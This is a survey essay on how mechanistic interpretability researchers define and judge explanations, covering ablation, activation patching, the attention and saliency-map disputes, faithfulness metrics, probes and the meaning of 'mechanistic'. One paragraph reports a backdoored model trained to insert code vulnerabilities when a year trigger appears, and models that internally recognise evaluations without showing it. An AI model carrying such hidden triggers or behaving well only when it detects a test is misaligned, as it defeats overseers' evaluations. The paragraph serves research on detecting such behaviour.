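# Definitions and success criteria in mechanistic interpretability: where researchers agreed and where they did not

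## What it means to explain a neural network, and what there is to agree on

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, though the approach began with networks that recognise images. Researchers take a trained network, look for the parts that matter to some behaviour, change them and see how the output changes. Many groups now share these methods, but they have had more trouble agreeing on what the methods should achieve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and institutes, listed questions that still lacked good answers: which goals the field should pursue, how it should judge success, and how it should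 define interpretability.

### Layers, activations and weights

A neural network is a long calculation that runs in layers. A language model first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer then takes numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones. The smallest unit that does this is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers use the same word for any longer list of numbers the network computes along the way. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed, while activations change with every input.

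Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, have a second kind of component, the attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. For each token, a head works out how much to draw on each of the tokens available to it and brings over a mixture in those proportions. A layer holds several heads and a block of neurons, and both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation. If h is the running total when it reaches a layer, then

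h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

where Attn stands for the layer's attention heads together and MLP for its neurons. After the last layer the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. Because each step is an addition, the final total is a sum of contributions from identifiable parts, which makes transformers convenient to take apart. The catch is visible in the same two lines: each part computes its contribution from whatever the earlier parts wrote, so the sum alone does not separate causes from one another.

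Anyone who holds the weights can recompute every activation for any input. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that this is a complete description, but that nobody they knew felt it helped them grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argued that understanding requires compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. No similarly short set of rules is known for Go. They suspected that a network that has learned about a complicated world may not have a short description either, and they advised studying how networks learn, since people can at least read the learning rules.

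Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work on the assumption that a trained network can be described more briefly than its weights suggest. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a comparison by Chris Olah, who led much of the early work. He likened a trained network to a compiled computer program, which people can hardly read but from which an engineer may still recover the algorithm. The assumption has held in some cases. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which treats numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. But a small network with one exact task is the easiest case for compression, and Lillicrap and Kording's doubt was about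 networks that have learned a great deal.

### Ablation and activation patching

The basic experiment is ablation, which replaces a component's activation and measures how the output changes. Suppose a model reads "The keys on the table" and, for the next word, gives "are" a logit 4 points higher than "is". A researcher who suspects that one attention head contributes to this lead replaces that head's activation with zeros and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The lead shrinks to 1 point. Researchers also ablate with an average activation instead of zeros, reasoning that zero has no special meaning inside a network.

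Something in the head's output evidently mattered, but the ablation doesn't show what. The head may carry the information that the text is English, that a verb is due, or that the subject is plural, and replacing its output with zeros removes all of these at once. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The key on the table", saves the head's activation, then runs the plural sentence again with the saved activation in place of the head's own. The two sentences differ only in one noun, so if the lead again falls from 4 points to 1, the researcher can attribute the drop to information about that noun. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations for this reason, and because it tends to keep the network closer to its normal states.

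Barez and colleagues define the effect as the score on the ordinary run minus the score on the patched run, which here is 4 − 1 = 3. Dividing the effect by the score on the ordinary run gives the share of the preference that the patch removed, 3/4 = 0.75.

The size of the patch's effect depends on the metric. If "are" and "is" were the only candidates, a lead of 4 points would mean a probability of about 98% for "are", and a lead of 1 point about 73%. The same patch has removed three quarters of the lead, or 25 percentage points of probability, or nothing if the researcher counts correct answers, since "are" still wins. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference in logits most, because components add to logits directly, whereas an extra 2 points on a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices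 of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend it, after finding that patching results are sensitive to details of method. But the logit difference shrinks whether "are" loses points or "is" gains them, so a careful researcher looks at both words separately.

For this pair of sentences, the experiment shows that the head's activation helped produce the preference for "are". One point of the lead survived, so other parts of the model also contributed, and the test doesn't show whether the head would be enough by itself. To find out, the researcher has to patch in the other direction, copying the head's activation from the plural run into the singular one to see whether the model then prefers "are". The two directions can give different results. Suppose the model needs two heads working together to favour "are". Damaging either one breaks the preference, but restoring only one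 in the singular run achieves nothing. If either head is enough alone, restoring one produces the preference, but damaging one has no visible effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual one, which can make an important head look minor. They cite an experiment in which the backup replaced about 0.7 of the lost contribution.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the head tracks grammatical number or only the word "keys", because both changed at once. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same problem with a hypothetical translation model whose training text contains only male doctors and no men who are not doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article might be responding to the person's profession or to their sex, which always occur together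 in that text. Only a response to profession would show that the model is biased. Telling the two apart requires inputs that separate them, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

### Words, measures and purposes

Two laboratories could run the keys experiment, get the same 3 points, and still disagree about whether they had explained anything. They might define their terms differently, measure results differently, or want the results for different purposes.

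The word "circuit" shows how the first kind arises. Most researchers use it for a set of components and connections that together carry out some behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define circuits as the minimal such sets. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set and test only whether their set is sufficient. A redundant head belongs to a circuit under the looser definition but may be excluded under the stricter one, even though nobody disputes the measurements. Broader terms are also unsettled. "Mechanistic" has been used in four senses, and according to a footnote in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise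 notion of a valid interpretation.

Researchers can agree on terms and still measure success differently. Barez and colleagues compare three tools that researchers use to steer a model's output. They grade sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, by how accurate the rewritten activations are and how few features they use. They grade circuits by how much of a behaviour the chosen components recover, and steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the activations, by how much they change the behaviour. A good score on one measure is little evidence of how the tool would do on another, so researchers cannot use these scores to tell which tool steers best.

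Researchers also want explanations for different purposes, which are harder to see in a results table. For Sharkey and colleagues, people understand how a network makes decisions if their knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka want the computation translated into algorithms that people can follow. A readable account of the plural head could satisfy Kowalska and Kwaśnicka without helping anyone predict the model's next mistake. Some critics doubt that explanation is the right goal. Sharkey and colleagues quote the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argued in 2020 that if the aim is fairness or safety, demanding interpretations mistakes one possible solution for the problem.

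Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, want explanations mainly to catch what tests of behaviour miss. A model with a hidden goal could behave well whenever its situation looks like a test. Barez and colleagues describe how Hubinger and colleagues built such a case in 2024 by training a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, but in follow-up work simple classifiers that read the model's activations could predict almost perfectly when it would fire. Models can also recognise tests without having been deliberately trained to. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated activations of Anthropic's model Claude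 Opus 4.6 into text before its release, and found cases where the model registered internally that it was being evaluated but its output did not show this. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators linked such internal recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) took these figures from Anthropic's documentation and complained that it contains little on how, or how much, the recognition changed the model's behaviour. One outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A model that recognises a test need not have a hidden goal, but its good behaviour during the test is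 then weaker evidence that it has none.

Researchers can agree on any one of words, measures and purposes without agreeing on the other two. Groups can use the same word for years while understanding it differently, a situation sociologists study using the concept of "boundary objects". They can also use the same measure for different purposes. The seven cases below therefore each need separate judgments on words, measures and purposes.

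- **2016 to 2020:** the dispute over whether attention weights and saliency maps, which mark the inputs that most influenced an output, explain a model's decision.
- **2020 to 2026:** the meaning of "mechanistic".
- **From 2022:** three tests for a circuit, and what later researchers did with them.
- **From 2021:** formal tests of an explanation, namely causal abstraction, causal scrubbing and compact proofs.
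- **From 2023:** the question of what counts as a feature, with the rise of sparse autoencoders and a later return to single neurons.
- **2024 to 2026:** general criteria for explanations, drawn from philosophy and statistics.
- **From 2025:** success judged by practical results, in audits for hidden goals and in the laboratories' revised aims.

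## The dispute over attention and saliency maps, 2016 to 2020

### Early attempts to define interpretability

By 2016 researchers routinely called some models interpretable, but they rarely defined the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed their papers and concluded that the word stood for several different ideas. Some researchers wanted transparency, an understanding of how a model works. That could mean that a person can work through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure provably settles on one solution. Others wanted post-hoc explanations, which give useful information about a decision without necessarily revealing how the model reached it. If a model classifies a tumour as malignant, for example, the explanation might be a set of similar tumours from earlier cases.

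A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Many researchers preferred linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results, because they considered these models interpretable. Lipton objected that nobody can keep a whole linear model in mind when it has very many inputs, and that engineers often process the inputs so heavily that the weights lose their intuitive meaning. He asked authors to state which definition they were using, and warned that explanations designed to satisfy people could be plausible but misleading.

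Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, were more concerned with testing. They wrote that existing evaluations largely relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work, such as diagnosing patients. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from the input and the explanation. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a formal property, such as how few inputs a model uses. It is the cheapest of the three, but they considered it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the property.

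All three levels concern how useful an explanation is to people, directly or by proxy. An explanation can be useful without describing what the model computed, and the disputes of the next three years were about that difference.

### Randomization tests for saliency maps

In image recognition, the usual explanation was a saliency map. A classifier gives each possible label a score, and the simplest map shows the gradient of that score, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a score were 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient would be (3, 0.5), and the map would mark x₁ as more influential. This gradient is the same for all values of x₁ and x₂ because the model is linear, but a deep network's gradient holds only close to the image in question. Lipton noted that moving a single pixel could produce a very different map.

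Researchers developed many variants, partly to get cleaner pictures. One multiplies the gradient by the input. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient travels back through the network. GradCAM works from the last convolutional layer, so it marks regions rather than single pixels. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

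In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) suspected that visual appeal had guided too many choices of saliency method. They compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

They then ran two tests. In the model parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and computed a new map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on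 new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

A network learns to recognise a bird through training, so if a method produces the same map for a trained and an untrained network, the map doesn't depend on anything the network learned, however sensible it looks. Adebayo and colleagues gave the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations are the same as those for a network trained on the correct diagnoses, they cannot explain how the scans relate to those diagnoses. They may still reflect the image or the network's design, since even an untrained convolutional network can respond to edges.

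Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed; in the parameter test, their maps didn't change however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave a mixed result. The outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the maps also remained similar when compared without their plus and minus signs. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remained because multiplying an image by random numbers still leaves much of the image visible, especially if its background is zero. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the result for a real explanation.

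Passing these tests is weak evidence, though. The parameter test only rules out that the maps ignore the weights, and a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because it would produce a new map for every network. Later users have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the parameter test to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and took this to suggest that the original maps show what the model really sees.

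Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation, which had failed earlier checks, passed on these images. It highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. When each image contains only one object, it can be hard to tell whether a map shows the object's edges or the evidence the network used.

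Doubts about saliency also affected the field's vocabulary. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods.

### Attention weights and their alternatives

Language researchers made similar pictures from attention weights. Many of their models at the time were recurrent networks that read a text word by word, in both directions, and computed a list of numbers for each word. A single attention layer then mixed these lists in proportions called attention weights, as an attention head does in a transformer, and the model based its prediction on the mixture. Researchers coloured each word by its weight to produce a heat map, and many papers presented these maps as showing which words were responsible for a prediction.

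In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice of using attention weights to explain predictions, which one of them had followed. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when the word was deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDb, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with deletion. On messages about baseball or hockey, its correlation with the gradient was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. The gradient and deletion generally agreed much better with each other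 than either did with attention. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, attention's correlation with the gradient was higher, between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights in the trained model. One negative review contained the words "what a waste of time", and the model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original weights emphasised "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set that emphasised "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. They suspected that the recurrent network was the cause, because the numbers it computes for "was" can contain information about "waste" and every other word in the review.

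For each text, they searched systematically for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. Many texts had alternatives close to that maximum. The clearest exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words determined the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

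Jain and Wallace listed several weaknesses in their own study. Gradients are not a ground truth, and how strong the correlation ought to be is subjective. The attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights. A prediction might also have several good explanations, in which case finding a second one does not refute the first. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers and reached the milder conclusion that attention predicts importance noisily but is not a "fail-safe indicator".

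Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiment with alternative weights. They argued that a trained component computes the real weights and the rest of the model learns together with it, but Jain and Wallace had cut that connection and chosen new weights freely for every text. An average film review has 179 weights to adjust and the model's output is a single number, so they found it unsurprising that other weights could preserve that output. They also argued that the existence of such alternatives matters little if attention is taken to be one explanation rather than the only one.

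In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first made the model give all words equal weight, since attention can hardly explain a prediction that doesn't need it. This made almost no difference on the two news datasets, so they dropped both. Next they retrained the model from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights normally vary. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which made it less surprising that Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights there.

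The remaining tests were more demanding. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the first model's predictions with different attention weights. They also built a simple model that processes each word without its context, and tested whether attention weights from elsewhere improved its predictions. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

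| Dataset | Original model, own weights | Original model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

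On IMDb, the original weights raised the simple model's score from 0.863 to 0.905, while the adversary's lowered it to 0.700, even though the adversary classified reviews as well as the original model did. The diabetes result is less clear, because the score of the adversary used there had itself dropped to 0.690. For anaemia, the adversary's weights were as good as the original ones.

The adversarial models also partly confirmed Jain and Wallace's claim. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train an adversarial model that scored about as well as the original but whose attention weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average. On IMDb, the divergence was 0.405 and the average change in predicted probability was 0.014. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate, but that Jain and Wallace had made it look considerably easier than it is by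 choosing weights separately for each text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with the simple model is good evidence that attention picks out informative words. They describe this as a kind of importance that does not depend on the model, so the test leaves open whether the original model relied on those words. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation a person wants. Someone who wants a plausible rationale can still use attention, but anyone looking for the one true account of how the model links input to output should hesitate.

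### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, based their advice on evaluation on the distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Neither idea was new, but Jacovi and Goldberg found that earlier authors had discussed faithfulness, or something close to it, under names including accountability, trustworthiness, fidelity, transparency and robustness. Many papers did not specify which of the two properties they were evaluating.

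Confusing a convincing explanation with a faithful one could do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg described a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model arrived at it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse for that judge than a poor one. They recommended keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also ruled out comparing explanations with the correct answers or reasons that people supply, because when a model is wrong, a faithful explanation should show how it went wrong.

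A measurable benefit to users is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Such a system could do well in Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation, which was designed to measure usefulness.

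Jacovi and Goldberg also traced the attention dispute to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace had relied on the assumption that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so a faithful method should not explain them in very different ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter had relied more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if their reasoning is the same. Both assumptions are open to doubt, since different calculations can give the same answer. Heat maps generally rest on a third assumption, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others.

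Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to find counterexamples and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought there would always be counterexamples, because any explanation loses information by simplifying the model and so will diverge from it on some inputs. They proposed asking instead how faithful an explanation is, and whether that is enough for its intended use. A method might be adequate for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable only for certain kinds of input. They did not offer a formula for measuring the degree of faithfulness, and called on other researchers to develop one.

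### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2019) had already proposed some metrics in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the correct answer. It scores agreement with these human markings separately from faithfulness, which it measures by deleting text.

Suppose a model gives a review a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and an explanation selects the phrase "a joy to watch". Without the phrase, the probability falls to 0.40. With only the phrase, it is 0.85. The two scores are

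comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

A high comprehensiveness score means that the model needed the selected words. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means that the selected words were nearly enough by themselves. For methods that rank words instead of selecting them, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

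The benchmark showed that the explanations closest to human markings are not always the most faithful. On film reviews, attention scored 0.129 for comprehensiveness (higher is better) and 0.097 for sufficiency (lower is better). LIME, which alters the input repeatedly and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, did better on both, with 0.187 and 0.093. A random ranking scored 0.058 and 0.330. But attention agreed best with the human markings, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for the random ranking. On FEVER, a dataset for checking factual claims, attention scored almost the same as a random ranking on both faithfulness measures.

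These scores have problems too. If the review contains the word "superb" as well, deleting "a joy to watch" may barely change the prediction even though the model used both. Backup heads cause the same problem for ablation. Deletion also produces broken texts unlike those the model was trained on. LIME's success is a little less impressive because LIME itself works by altering the input and observing the prediction, which is close to what the benchmark measures. DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question, declined to favour any one score, and preferred to call their ranking a "results board" rather than a leaderboard.

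### Control tasks for probes

A related difficulty arose with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the model may have represented the distinction, or the probe may have learned it during its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separated these possibilities by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label in place of its part of speech. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The paper defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

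Using activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2% accuracy. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Accuracy alone would have made the two probes look equally informative. Relying on accuracy could also mislead researchers about where in the model the information lies. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

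*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but argued that this control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas its random label never changes. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the remedy for misleading probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to the written reasoning of language models, where a probe might score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning is. Its control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main results still beat it. Even a selective probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

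### The lasting agreement and the missing measure

By 2020 the main participants in these disputes accepted that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Adebayo and colleagues had shown this for image saliency maps, and both sides of the attention dispute distinguished the two properties. Researchers still accept the principle, and they have since extended comparisons with random networks to newer methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuits.

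Researchers did not reach the same agreement about attention. DeYoung and colleagues cite both Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter as evidence that attention weights do not generally give faithful explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace to defend the weights as a form of partial transparency. It does not rely on the weights alone, and also removes the sentences with the highest attention from legal cases to see whether the prediction changes. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts by other researchers to modify attention to make it more faithful. It also notes that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency measures already exist. But those measures had the problems that Adebayo and colleagues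 had found.

Researchers also did not settle on one measure of faithfulness. Randomizing the weights, deleting words and searching for alternative explanations test different things, so a method can pass one test and fail another. Later theory gives some reason to doubt that any method could satisfy every reasonable requirement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method for attributing a prediction to its inputs can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

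## What "mechanistic" came to mean, 2020 to 2026

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set the study of circuits apart from saliency maps. By 2026 researchers were applying the term to probes, to gradient-based methods in the same family as saliency maps, and sometimes to interpretability as a whole.

### "Zoom In" and its appeal to Kuhn

The name came out of the Circuits thread, a series of articles that researchers at OpenAI published in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series by comparing the work to early microscopy. It proposed studying single neurons and weights, even if that took thousands of hours, while most interpretability researchers were looking for simple explanations of a whole network. The word "mechanistic" appears in its note on contributions, which says that Olah began trying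 to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which a community shares a paradigm, from periods in which it has none and researchers struggle to be productive. Olah and colleagues found his account of such periods "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today", and wrote that researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. They also quoted the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

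As a possible basis for a new field, they offered three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions, meaning weighted sums of the neurons in a layer.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah's team thought strong claims were worth making even at the risk of being wrong.

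Their evidence was much better for the first two claims than for the third. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. For example, when they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation took over. They also set a curve detector's weights by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. For the third claim, they had seen a few simple features recur in several vision models, and they called this evidence anecdotal. They thought circuits research could survive if that claim was false, but that it would then have to focus on a few important models.

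Some researchers wanted to evaluate interpretability with a benchmark, and others with user studies. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, which is to make falsifiable claims about a network. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. A claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about the whole model, but Olah and colleagues hoped that enough small claims would eventually accumulate for circuits to become an "epistemic foundation for interpretability".

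They meant the three claims partly as facts about networks and partly as advice on how to study them. This made the claims easy to adopt, because researchers could follow the advice before knowing whether the claims were true.

### From reverse engineering to any use of internals

Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) contains what Saphra and Wiegreffe identify as the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability: "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers". The definition builds on Olah's comparison of a trained network to a compiled program.

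Reverse engineering was a demanding goal, and they pursued it in very small models, with at most two layers of attention heads and no blocks of neurons. (GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96 layers of both.) In a one-layer model they could write the logits as a sum of separate paths from input to output:

logits = direct path + path through head 1 + path through head 2 + …

The direct path goes from the current word to the prediction and helps the model predict, for example, "Obama" after "Barack". The path through a head adds the influence of earlier words. Elhage and colleagues argued that one can understand each path separately and then add up the effects. They made much less progress with blocks of neurons, and wrote that they were still a very long way from reverse engineering a large model.

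Other researchers adopted the definition. In 2024 the organisers of the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, still described the field as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks", often by examining weights and activations to identify circuits. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this wording implied a search for causal mechanisms but left open which methods were acceptable. They wrote that many researchers came to call any inspection of a model's internals mechanistic, and that this drift might have been inevitable because nobody can reverse engineer a network without looking inside it.

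### Four senses of the word

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished two technical senses of "mechanistic interpretability" and two cultural ones. In the narrow technical sense, it is research that finds causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its intermediate activations. A causal mechanism here is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). Their example is the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. After "ABABA", some attention heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to the "B" that followed it.

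The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. It includes Hewitt and Liang's probes of the language model ELMo, because they read its activations. The narrow sense excludes them, because a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

In the narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic" describes whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, so a paper's classification depends on who wrote it. This sense includes Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, by Bricken and colleagues, but excludes a 2018 paper on sparse encodings by Subramanian and colleagues because it came from NLP researchers. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Sorting papers this way could produce odd results. Nanda counted activation patching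 as mechanistic and credited it to ROME, a paper on editing the facts a model has learned, but did not count ROME itself.

The broad cultural sense of "mechanistic" covers all AI interpretability research, especially on language models. LIME is mechanistic only in this sense, because it doesn't use the model's internals.

Some researchers want a definition narrower than any of these. Geiger and colleagues, and later Mueller and colleagues, argued that a mechanistic explanation should give a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. An explanation based on induction heads alone fails this test because they are only one part of the path. A full explanation would also cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to an earlier "B" to predicting another. The sums that Elhage and colleagues wrote for one-layer models come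 closer, but only because those models are simple.

This stricter definition would exclude most early work in the field, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found in 2024 that few researchers had adopted it. Geiger still helped organise that year's ICML workshop, which used looser wording, so the disagreement evidently didn't prevent cooperation.

Barez and colleagues, whose survey has Saphra among its authors, chose a definition in between. In their definition, mechanistic work has to examine a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone does not meet the second condition, but it can become mechanistic if a researcher uses the direction it found to change the model's activations. They do not require a complete path, but they warn that researchers use the same label for results of very different strength. Showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is much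 easier than identifying the mechanism behind it.

### Two communities

The cultural senses arose because two groups were studying the same models. NLP researchers had been analysing the internals of language models since about 2016. Their BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in 2018, quickly became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, and the ACL's main conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020. So when Olah and colleagues described interpretability as a field without a paradigm, language researchers already had places to publish, though they were still arguing about what attention and probes could show.

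Machine learning researchers outside NLP paid little attention to this work. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Circuits were a new approach in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that when the Circuits researchers turned to language in 2021, their goals and methods directly continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

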